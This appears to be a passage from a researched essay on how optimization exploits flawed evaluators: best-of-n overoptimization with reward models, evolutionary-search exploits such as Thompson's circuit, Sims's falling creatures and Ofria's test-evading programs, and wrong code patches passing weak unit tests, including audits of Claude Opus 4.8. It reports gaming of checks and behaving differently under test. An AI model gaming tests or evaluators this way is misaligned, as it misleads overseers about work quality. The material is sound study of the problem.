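Khalaf and colleagues tell the four curves apart by whether quality rises or falls at each end of the percentile scale. The top end determines what happens when n is very large, because almost every winner then comes from there. The bottom end is a poor guide to how the curve begins, because a second draft raises average quality if and only if quality and percentile are positively correlated across all drafts. (The percentile u of the higher-scoring of two drafts has density 2u, compared with 1 for a single draft, and averaging quality against the difference, 2u − 1, gives twice the covariance.) An evaluator can easily meet this condition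 and still fail at the top, as the judge in the one-in-100 example does with its correlation of 0.94.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the peak with an example that can be solved exactly. They set true quality proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is a draft's percentile, so quality is highest at 12/13, or about 0.92. Under best-of-n, average quality is proportional to n/[(n + 12)(n + 13)], which is highest at n = 12 and n = 13 equally. The winner of 12 drafts has an average percentile of exactly 12/13, where quality is highest, and larger searches overshoot that point on average.

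Their experiments used Pythia, a family of small open language models. In the first, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The researchers used a reward model's scores as a stand-in for true quality, and made a flawed evaluator by reversing the ranking among the top 5 to 20 percent of summaries, depending on the version. This design guaranteed that quality would rise and then fall as the number of drafts grew. Even with only the top 5 percent reversed, a gentler selection rule, tuned with knowledge of the true scores, did about 10 percent better than plain best-of-n from around fifty drafts onwards.

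The second experiment let the faults arise by themselves. A Pythia generator wrote 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. The researchers then trained evaluators of only 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 gold-labelled pairs, in some runs flipping a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Some of these evaluators produced the rise and fall. In other cases the evaluator disagreed with the gold model throughout, and the best policy was not to select at all. So an evaluator can be bad enough that the hacking threshold is a single draft. (The same researchers' method for locating the threshold, HedgeTune, comes up later among the ways to limit gaming.)

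### The dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

Choosing n well makes sense only if best-of-n is a good way to use the drafts. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argued in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n often isn't, even with the ideal n.

The winner's average true quality is compared with that of a better generator that a user would like to match. Two quantities determine how close a search can come. The evaluator's typical error, ε, is the square root of its average squared error on single drafts. *Coverage*, C, measures how much more often the better generator writes its outputs than the actual generator does, averaged over the better generator's outputs. If C is 50, the actual generator writes such outputs roughly a fiftieth as often, and the search needs about fifty drafts to find one.

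With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n falls short of the better generator by at most about

C/n + ε√n.

The first term is the loss from drawing too few drafts, and the second is the loss from selecting for the evaluator's mistakes. Best-of-n multiplies an output's frequency by at most n, so the average squared error among the selected drafts is at most nε², and the typical error is at most ε√n. The two terms balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3).

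No method can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C, and Huang and colleagues present a selection rule, more complicated than best-of-n, that reaches this limit. If the evaluator's error shrinks a thousandfold, the best possible guarantee also improves a thousandfold, but the guarantee for best-of-n improves only a hundredfold. They constructed cases in which best-of-n does this badly whatever n the user picks. This happens because raising n finds better drafts but also exposes the search to more of the evaluator's mistakes, and best-of-n has no other setting that can separate the two effects.

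The disadvantage disappears under a stricter condition called uniform coverage, which limits the largest ratio between the two generators' frequencies instead of the average one. The largest ratio can far exceed the average. If the better generator writes 99.9 percent of its outputs about as often as the actual one does, and the remaining 0.1 percent a thousand times as often, the average ratio is about 2 and the largest is 1,000. For questions with right and wrong answers, the two ratios are equal, because a generator that wrote only right answers, in their existing proportions, would make each of them more frequent by the same factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then close to optimal.

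Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion by instead measuring success by the *win rate*, the chance that the winner is truly better than a random draft, with ties counting as half. (Adam Block worked on both papers.) They measured the evaluator's error as the share of random pairs it puts in the wrong order. They proved that, by this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an n still does harm, because the part of the shortfall due to the evaluator's mistakes can grow in proportion to n.

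One argument for using the win rate is that reward models mostly learn from people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and nobody observes a true numerical quality. Another is that multiplying all the scores by ten changes the squared error but not the choice of winner. Both points are fair. The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other, because they concern different goals and different kinds of error, and they agree for right-or-wrong questions.

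Average quality depends on how bad a failure is, while the win rate does not. In the one-in-100 example, average quality peaks at 17 drafts, but the win rate peaks at about 10, where the winner beats a random draft 84 percent of the time. At 100 drafts, average quality is still above that of a single draft, but the win rate has dropped to 47 percent, slightly worse than not searching. If the exploit had a true quality of −100 instead of −1, as it might if the output were a program that deletes the user's files, average quality would fall with the second draft, and by that measure it would be best not to search at all. Because the win rate counts a disastrous loss the same as a narrow one, it would still be 82 percent at ten drafts.

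Sriraman and Block also prove that a small share of misordered pairs doesn't guarantee a small loss in average quality. The constructions that Huang and colleagues used against best-of-n rely on rare outputs that greatly reduce average quality when misjudged but barely affect a win rate. The win rate is therefore a reasonable goal for choosing among chat replies, where a poor reply does no further harm. For an agent that acts on the winning output, average quality is the safer measure, and the win rate is no evidence that a search is harmless.

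The main experiments by Huang and colleagues can't show which theory is correct, because they used mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. Every answer to these is right or wrong, and both theories predict that a well-tuned best-of-n will do well on them.

### Curves from newer models

The same experiments tell us more about how much the evaluator matters. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote the answers, and four open reward models each chose the best of 8,192. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single draft.

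| Evaluator | Parameters | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Three of the four evaluators still improved results on every task at 8,192 drafts. Only OASST made results worse, on GSM8K and MMLU, though the MMLU loss is barely outside the margin of error. Its small gain on MATH is within the margin. Larger evaluators weren't always better, as the 3-billion-parameter one did far better on MATH than the 7-billion one. A gain at 8,192 drafts doesn't rule out a higher peak with fewer drafts, so Gemma-RM's 4.1 percent gain could be what is left of a larger one.

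In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured accuracy as the number of drafts grew to 512. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and the main evaluator was again OASST. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 drafts. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, it fell from 11.5 to 8.5 percent. Accuracy fell most on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

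That last fall is far steeper than a gradual accumulation of noise would produce. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to unusual responses that score well for superficial reasons, which is the explanation Gao and colleagues gave for β. They have some evidence for this, because lowering the scores of responses unlike the generator's typical output removed most of the decline on GSM8K. This method is a form of pessimism, discussed later with the other remedies. They also tried two newer Skywork reward models on GSM8K, with roughly 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Both showed the same rise and fall, and both did worse than OASST, so a newer evaluator isn't necessarily safer.

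These evaluators and generators are all small, so it is risky to apply the numbers to the strongest models of 2026. A stronger generator may produce fewer persuasive errors, which in the one-in-100 example moves the peak to a larger n, but it may also produce errors that are harder to detect. The same method of measurement still works for stronger models, by drawing many drafts once, scoring them all with both the evaluator and a trusted check, and computing the average true quality of the winner for each n.

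The trusted check has to cover enough drafts to include the rare ones that win large searches. In the one-in-100 example, a user who read fifty random drafts would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no exploit, and could reasonably conclude that the judge was sound. Best-of-100 would return the exploit about 63 percent of the time. The threshold also differs between prompts, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know for any particular one. A value of n that is best on average will therefore be too high for some prompts and needlessly low for others.

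## Evaluator flaws found by evolutionary and black-box optimization

Researchers have encountered exploits produced by evolutionary search since at least the 1990s. Their programs usually generated candidates by random mutation, which contains no information about the evaluator and no tendencies learned in earlier training. Gaming in these systems therefore comes from selection and from how the program represents candidates.

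Evolutionary search is a kind of *black-box optimization*, in which the search submits candidates to an evaluator and receives only their scores. Evolutionary researchers call the evaluator a *fitness function*. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them, many of them with exploits.

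### How blind search finds a flaw

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used evolutionary search to design a circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the wiring of a reconfigurable chip. The program began with 50 random strings. In each generation, it loaded every string onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and computed a score from the output voltage. It kept the best string unchanged and replaced the other 49 with offspring, favouring high scorers as parents. It sometimes spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each child.

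On average, the top string produced twice as many offspring as the middle one. If a mutation puts a string on top and no later change spoils it, the share of the population carrying it grows from p to about p(2 − p) in one generation. A mutation carried by one string in fifty spreads to about 73 percent of the population after six generations and 99 percent after eight. It spreads at the same rate whether it improves the circuit or moves it towards exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

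None of the first fifty strings could do the task. The best of them output a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. The last visible faults disappeared after about 4,100 generations, and the full run of 5,000 took roughly 250,000 tests. Best-of-n sampling with that many random strings would have been at most 250,000 times as likely to find a working circuit as a single random draw, and the number of possible strings has 542 digits.

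A search can improve step by step only if the score rewards small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, in which the score registered only whether the voltage was above or below the chip's logic threshold, failed. Likewise, a search easily finds an evaluator flaw if each step towards it raises the score a little, but finds it only by chance if the score doesn't rise until every piece is in place.

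Search also finds a behaviour more easily when many candidates share it. Lehman and colleagues describe small two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers by slight corrections to left and right, which only a narrow range of settings produces. Some evolved robots spun their way to the light instead, because a far larger range of settings produces spinning. Spinning worked well, so it was not an exploit, but an exploit that many settings produce has the same advantage over an intended solution that few produce.

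### An objective with a missing constraint

Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures had bodies of jointed blocks and simple neural networks that moved the joints, and the two evolved together. Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land, and scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to get further.

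Falling won because every bit of extra height raises the score, whereas walking earns little until several joints coordinate. A rigid tower h metres tall that topples without sliding moves its centre h/2 metres sideways, which gives an average speed of h/20 metres per second. The flaw was in the score rather than the simulation, since real towers also fall. The score did not require the speed to come from the creature's own effort. Sims added this requirement by switching off friction and muscle forces and letting each creature collapse until its centre of mass stopped sinking, before the clock started.

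A repair of this kind can open another loophole. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced motionless towers. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new winners scored almost ten times higher without jumping. They were long poles with a heavy head that kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have closed this loophole, because a somersaulting creature always has some part near the ground. The score for DeepMind's block-stacking robot arm had the same weakness as Krcah's second measure.

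People tend to omit constraints that seem too obvious to write down. One evolved lens system performed twice as well as designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In a geophysics project, Marc Schoenauer's team inferred underground rock layers from echoes, using a standard criterion from the field. An expert who looked at the high-scoring layouts said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could mistake them for solutions.

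### A simulator with the wrong physics

In other cases, the winning behaviour could not happen outside the simulator. Nick Cheney and others evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator advanced in larger time steps when a robot had fewer cells, on the assumption that small bodies are more stable. Lehman and colleagues explain what followed:

1. A robot with only a few cells received a large time step.
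2. During a single step, its lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision.
3. The program corrected the error by pushing the cells back up.
4. Each push added energy that the robot had not supplied, so the robot vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

Cheney's team raised the minimum size, added damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

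A search that succeeds much too quickly may be exploiting a flaw in its evaluator. In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and expected it to take many generations. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. It then calculated no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score. On a real carrier, the software would have braked the aircraft with enormous force.

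Search can exploit flaws even in an evaluator that experts trust. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-vetted model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched the model, the next top-scoring arrangements violated a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration. Their model may well have been accurate for any arrangement a physicist would think of trying, but the search was not limited to those.

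### A physical channel nobody meant to provide

Testing candidates on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but the physical surroundings can affect the results. Thompson's circuit had no clock and no timing components. Each of its hundred logic cells responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times shorter than the periods of the tones. To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed one cell after another at a constant value, leaving it fixed if performance didn't suffer. Only 32 cells mattered. Fixing some of these made the circuit worse even though they had no wired path to the output. Thompson suspected that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

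The timing mechanism remained unclear. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* suggests that it was parasitic capacitance, the small amounts of charge that parts of a chip store though no one designed them to. Circuit designers normally follow rules that keep such effects from mattering. Thompson's program imposed no such rules, and the score depended only on the output.

In Bird and Layzell's own example, the channel extended beyond the circuit. Layzell wanted a network of ten transistors to oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors. Random transistor networks rarely oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation could not guide the search. Layzell therefore rewarded any output with a large amplitude, even if it was noise.

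Some high-scoring circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory instead of oscillating stably. The score used twenty samples taken over two milliseconds, about as long as the radio signals stayed steady. On an oscilloscope, which shows the signal over a longer time, the output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high resistance that the receiver needed. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird's suspicion that a single mutation first let a circuit pick up the signals. The reward for amplitude would then have favoured circuits that amplified them.

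Like the radio, other circuits depended on their surroundings. Some stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, which had been giving the current a path to ground. Some genuine oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

### A learned scorer outside its data

Unlike these evaluators, whose rules were all written by programmers, a learned evaluator extracts its rules from examples, and its scores may mean little for candidates unlike those examples. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested this by evolving pictures to raise the confidence of image classifiers whose weights stayed fixed. Their program altered pictures at random and kept the one with the highest confidence so far for each category. One classifier misread fewer than 1 percent of ordinary images of handwritten digits. In under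 fifty generations, the search produced pictures that this classifier labelled as digits with 99.99 percent confidence, though they looked nothing like digits to a person.

A classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool, and how much harder depended on the generator. When each pixel mutated separately, the classifier's median confidence was 21.59 percent after 20,000 generations, although confidence exceeded 99 percent in 45 categories. When Nguyen and colleagues instead built each picture from mathematical functions that tend to produce symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. The evaluator and the selection rule were the same in both cases, so even a generator that is only a scheme for random mutation strongly affects which flaws a search can reach.

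The same kind of pattern-based generator had produced recognisable objects on Picbreeder, a website where people choose which images to breed from, and the classifier often labelled them correctly. When selection depended only on the classifier's confidence, the winning images instead contained fragments, such as the orange of a starfish against blue water or the red stitching of a baseball. A few such features were enough for the classifier to distinguish one category from the other 999.

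Nguyen and colleagues tried to repair the digit classifier by retraining it with the fooling pictures as a separate category. The new classifier rejected the old pictures, but a new search fooled it too, and this continued through many rounds of retraining. Some of the pictures also fooled classifiers that the search had not used, while others fooled only the original.

That comparison with a second classifier is also useful in engineering, where designers often search with a *surrogate model*, a learned substitute for a costly measurement. In drug discovery, for example, a search looks for molecules that a model predicts will act on a target protein. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues split a set of known molecules into two halves. They trained two predictors on one half and a third on the other, and let the search use only one of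 the first two. A truly active molecule should score well on all three.

Searches for molecules with a high predicted score often produce ones that score high with the predictor being optimised but low with control predictors, according to *Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation* (2021). Its journal version, *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the result on three datasets with three search algorithms, running each algorithm ten times. All of these scores are predictions rather than laboratory measurements, so a low control score shows that the high score is unreliable but doesn't show that the molecule is inactive.

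The 2021 paper attributes the problem to the predictors rather than the search. The journal version reports that, even before any optimisation, the top-scoring 5 percent of molecules in a separate test set were biased in how closely they resembled the two halves of the data. This is a good reason to examine the predictor first, but it doesn't rule out the search as a contributor, because the search returns only top scorers and so makes a bias among them matter far more.

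Another response is to keep the generator close to the data. *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* (2020) describes a method that builds new molecules from pieces of known active ones. On a standard measure of distance, its molecules for one target were 6.88 from the known active ones, compared with 28.63 for an earlier generator. For molecules that had to act on two targets at once, the figures were 25.52 and 36.75, a smaller advantage on a harder task. Staying closer to the data makes the predictions more believable but doesn't test whether they are correct.

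Renz and colleagues exploited Guacamol, a common benchmark for molecule generators, by making tiny changes to molecules from its training set. This method beat every model but one because the benchmark counted the slightly altered molecules as new.

### Telling an exploit from a legitimate surprise

A solution that looks like an exploit can be valid. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for passing on the correct one of several input signals, and the winner seemed to have too few rules to do this. The team suspected a bug, but when they tested the winner on every possible input, it was always right. It worked with so few rules because it relied partly on the order in which the system applied them.

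This suggests a general test, which is to remove the suspected flaw from the evaluator and score the same candidate again. If the score drops sharply, the candidate was an exploit; otherwise it was a legitimate surprise, however odd it looks. Sims's towers fail the test because they go nowhere if timing starts after they have fallen. The repaired score must reflect what people wanted before they saw the winner, because otherwise anyone could call an unwelcome result an exploit or a welcome one legitimate.

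Thompson's circuit is harder to classify because it did the task. Its output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. It also gave steady answers for frequencies the search had never used, high from about 4.5 kHz upwards and low from about 1.6 kHz downwards. Lehman and colleagues list it among the legitimate solutions, but they overstate its fragility by writing that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. Thompson found that it worked perfectly over a 10°C range, the same range as during the search, and had minor faults at 23.5°C and 43°C.

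The circuit depended on its particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another string from the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

Whether this makes the circuit an exploit depends on its purpose. Thompson wanted to see what a search could do when it was free to use all the physical behaviour of real silicon. One chip was a fair test of that, so the result was surprising but legitimate. A manufacturer who wanted to load the same design onto thousands of chips would need a test that covered many of them. For that use, testing on one chip was a flaw that accounted for part of the circuit's score. The circuit kept most of its score after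 the move, so it would be a partial exploit at worst. Thompson planned to fix the test for such uses by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures.

The same experiment had a flaw that counts as an exploit whatever the experiment's purpose was. The device that measured the output responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned some points under the original formula. The search got stuck on such circuits until Thompson adjusted two constants.

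The evolved radio is also an exploit. Layzell wanted a circuit that generated its own oscillation, but this one only amplified a signal from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell value it as a rare example of a device whose sensor nobody had specified. It may well be one, but the score was not meant to select for that.

### What selected anecdotes can establish

These stories give little support to Lehman and colleagues' conclusion that surprises are common, because nobody counted the searches that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published what they call a "greatest hits" collection. If a thousand researchers had each run ten experiments, 90 stories would amount to one in about 110 experiments. If each had run a hundred, it would be one in about 1,100, and the collection is compatible with either rate.

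Reporting bias also makes evaluator flaws look rarer than they are. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix the evaluator, repeat the search and publish only the run that worked. They suggest a survey of practitioners, which would at least provide a denominator for estimating how common these flaws are, although it would rely on people's memories.

Some experiments report how many attempts they made. Half of Layzell's twenty runs produced real oscillators, though Bird and Layzell don't say how many of the others produced radios. Nguyen and colleagues searched for pictures in all 1,000 categories and reported the failures along with the successes. Rogero cites an audit in which the coding company Cursor examined 731 attempts at software tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer. Each of these figures applies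 to one evaluator and one generator. A rate may not hold for a different generator, as the gap between 21.59 and 88.11 percent in the picture experiment shows.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a system can behave well in a test and differently outside it without any grasp of its situation. Charles Ofria ran a population of small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population stayed flat for a while and then rose anyway.

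The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

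These programs were short lists of instructions and had no representation of Ofria or the test's purpose. The filter removed mutants that were fast during the test, which left those that were slow during the test and fast elsewhere. Behaving differently in testing and in use is therefore not enough to show that a system intends to deceive.

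## Pass-or-fail tests and the ceiling set by false positives

Ofria's filter either kept or deleted each mutant. Programmers check most code in a similar pass-or-fail way, with unit tests. When a loop resamples until the tests pass, all passing programs score the same, so the search can't drift towards ever more extreme scores as it can with a graded evaluator. False positives, which are incorrect programs that pass the tests, limit the search instead.

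Suppose each attempt at a task has a chance p of being correct and a chance f of being wrong but passing anyway. Correct programs always pass, and the loop discards everything that fails and tries again. It returns a correct program at attempt k if the first k − 1 attempts fail and the kth is correct, which has probability (1 − p − f)ᵏ⁻¹ × p. Summing over n attempts gives the chance of a correct result:

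[p/(p + f)] × [1 − (1 − p − f)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance that a passing program is correct. It doesn't depend on n, so resampling can't raise the result above it. The second factor is the chance that at least one of n attempts passes, which approaches 1 as n grows. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds for a search that draws all n candidates and picks at random among those that pass, so stopping at the first pass doesn't reduce the chance of a correct result.

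The ceiling depends on the ratio of f to p. With p = 0.6 and f = 0.01, 98 percent of accepted programs are correct. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.02, only a third of accepted programs are correct, even though the tests pass one wrong program in fifty.

### Why persistence admits the hard tasks

On a single task, accepted answers are equally reliable however long the loop runs. Across many tasks, they become less reliable as the loop runs longer, because it finishes the easy tasks first. An example is an even mix of easy tasks (p = 0.6, f = 0.01) and hard tasks (p = 0.01, f = 0.02).

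| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct answer | Tasks with a wrong answer that passed | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 1.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 47.7% | 3.7% | 93% |
| 5 | 51.1% | 5.5% | 90% |
| 20 | 56.8% | 16.0% | 78% |
| 100 | 65.1% | 32.6% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 65.8% | 34.2% | 66% |

After one attempt, 61 of every 64 accepted answers come from easy tasks. After five, the loop has finished 99 percent of the easy tasks, and nearly all the answers it accepts from then on come from hard tasks, where two-thirds of accepted answers are wrong.

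The number of correct answers never falls with more attempts, so a user who can ignore the wrong ones should keep making attempts. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is five attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the best limit is three, and at twenty attempts the harm outweighs the good. Unlimited attempts are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a correct one does good, because a hard task yields two wrong answers for each correct one.

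### Program repair before language models

Software researchers ran into this problem well before language models could write usable code. GenProg, an automatic bug-repair system, applied evolutionary search to large C programs and favoured variants that passed more tests. For most of its bugs, only one test failed initially, so no candidate could score between the original program and a complete pass. GenProg therefore worked much like a loop that resamples until the tests pass.

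GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues re-ran the 414 published patches for *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). Only 110 gave the right output on the tests they had supposedly passed. Five were correct, covering just two defects.

The 304 patches that failed on re-running had first passed because of how GenProg read the test results. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash the script that should have reported the failure, and GenProg counted such a crash as a pass.

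Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of the program or making it exit early. Typically, only the test that exposed the bug used the affected feature, so removing the feature made all the tests pass. One group of patches removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff and reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Others left gzip, a compression tool, unable to decompress ordinary files.

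To see how weak the tests were, Qi and colleagues wrote a repair system called Kali that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for three, while GenProg found them for 18 and two. They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. Better tests lowered f, but p was zero or close to it for these defects, so there were no correct patches for the tests to accept.

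Letting a generator try more kinds of patches can lead it to find fewer correct ones. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined the patches that two later systems, SPR and Prophet, could produce for 69 of these defects. The systems could produce no correct patch for 45 of the defects, and no more than four for any of the others. Wrong patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, or by tens to one for PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program. When the systems were allowed more kinds of changes, they could produce correct patches for more defects but often found fewer of them, partly because testing took longer and partly because a wrong patch passed first.

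The order of the attempts helped a great deal. Prophet first tried patches that resembled successful human ones, and the first patch to pass was correct for 15 of the 19 defects it could repair. With SPR, which relied on hand-written rules, the first patch to pass was correct for 11. Information from outside the tests can therefore raise p relative to f, and language models have much more of it than Prophet did.

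### Resampling with language models

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a weak language model could match a strong one if given enough attempts. They used two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, and accepted programs that passed the original unit tests. As a held-out check, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions of the collections with many more tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The models ranged from Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o and are all old by now.

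The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs failed the extended tests. For many of the weaker models, programs that had passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Resampling can't bring such a model up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, because the accuracy of its passing programs is the ceiling. The difference came mostly from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90 percent of passing programs were correct.

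The figures for Llama 3.1 8B resemble the worked example. Stroebl and colleagues class 58 percent of the HumanEval tasks as easy for this model and the rest as hard. Each attempt has an 87 percent chance of producing a correct program on an easy task and a 13 percent chance on a hard one. Wrong programs pass the tests a quarter of the time. At these rates, 84 percent of accepted programs would be correct with one attempt per task and 72 percent with unlimited attempts.

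Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best number of attempts when wrong programs carry a penalty. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. With a low penalty, the best limit was much higher for some models, such as Code Llama, than for others, and they found no intuitive reason for this.

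It would be easy to conclude that weak models write more deceptive programs. Iyengar reused the same HumanEval samples to measure how often a wrong program passes, and the rate was 1.5 percent for Vicuna 7B and 31 percent for GPT-4o. A weak model's passing programs are less reliable because it writes so many more wrong ones. Suppose a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and 1.5 percent of its wrong programs pass. Then 88 percent of its passing programs are correct. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and 31 percent of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 97 percent. (Some of GPT-4o's high rate may simply reflect which tasks it still gets wrong, since a trap subtle enough to catch a strong model may also have escaped whoever wrote the tests.)

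The case for heavy resampling came largely from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sample passes. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from public software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. At the time, the best system with a single attempt solved 43 percent. The same tests picked the patches and graded them, so a false positive counted as a success. If a model can't fix a particular bug but 1 percent of its patches pass the tests anyway, 250 attempts have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one passing patch. The tests therefore picked out a real fix for at most 56 percent of the bugs.

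Brown and colleagues reported that for 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave different verdicts on the same patch when run again. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that fails to order the items still passes whenever they happen to come out in the right order. Repeated attempts make such a lucky pass more likely, although the results looked similar without the affected problems.

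In CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, the tests made the opposite error on 35 of the 122 problems checked, rejecting solutions known to be correct. Such rejections waste time. If the tests also accept some wrong answers, the rejections lower the ceiling too, because p then counts only the correct programs that pass. If the tests in the worked example rejected half the correct answers to hard tasks, the share of accepted answers on those tasks that are correct would fall from 33 to 20 percent.

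### Newer models and stronger tests

Recent models still produce many patches that pass and are wrong, though how many depends on how hard the auditors look. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write a patch for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of the same kind of bug reports. Hidden tests passed 85.0 percent. Language-model auditors then searched for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' own fix, and only 58.2 percent of the issues still had a patch that survived. That is a loss of nearly a third of the passing patches. (Ma and colleagues put it at 26.8 percent, but that is the loss as a share of all 500 issues.)

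A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix without being wrong, so the estimate of a third is probably too high. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review an earlier audit of 877 passing patches from the same benchmark. Running all the developers' tests, not just the selected ones, showed that 68 patches were wrong. Comparing the patches' behaviour with that of the developers' fixes flagged 260. People examined 77 of those and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

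Other audits found intermediate or lower false-positive rates. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that writes incorrect patches that pass the existing tests, then adds tests to reject them. Wu and colleagues report that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the top system's score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found only 4 errors among 216 passing patches that differed from the reference solution. Its tasks started from nearly correct programs and had tests designed to catch mistakes.

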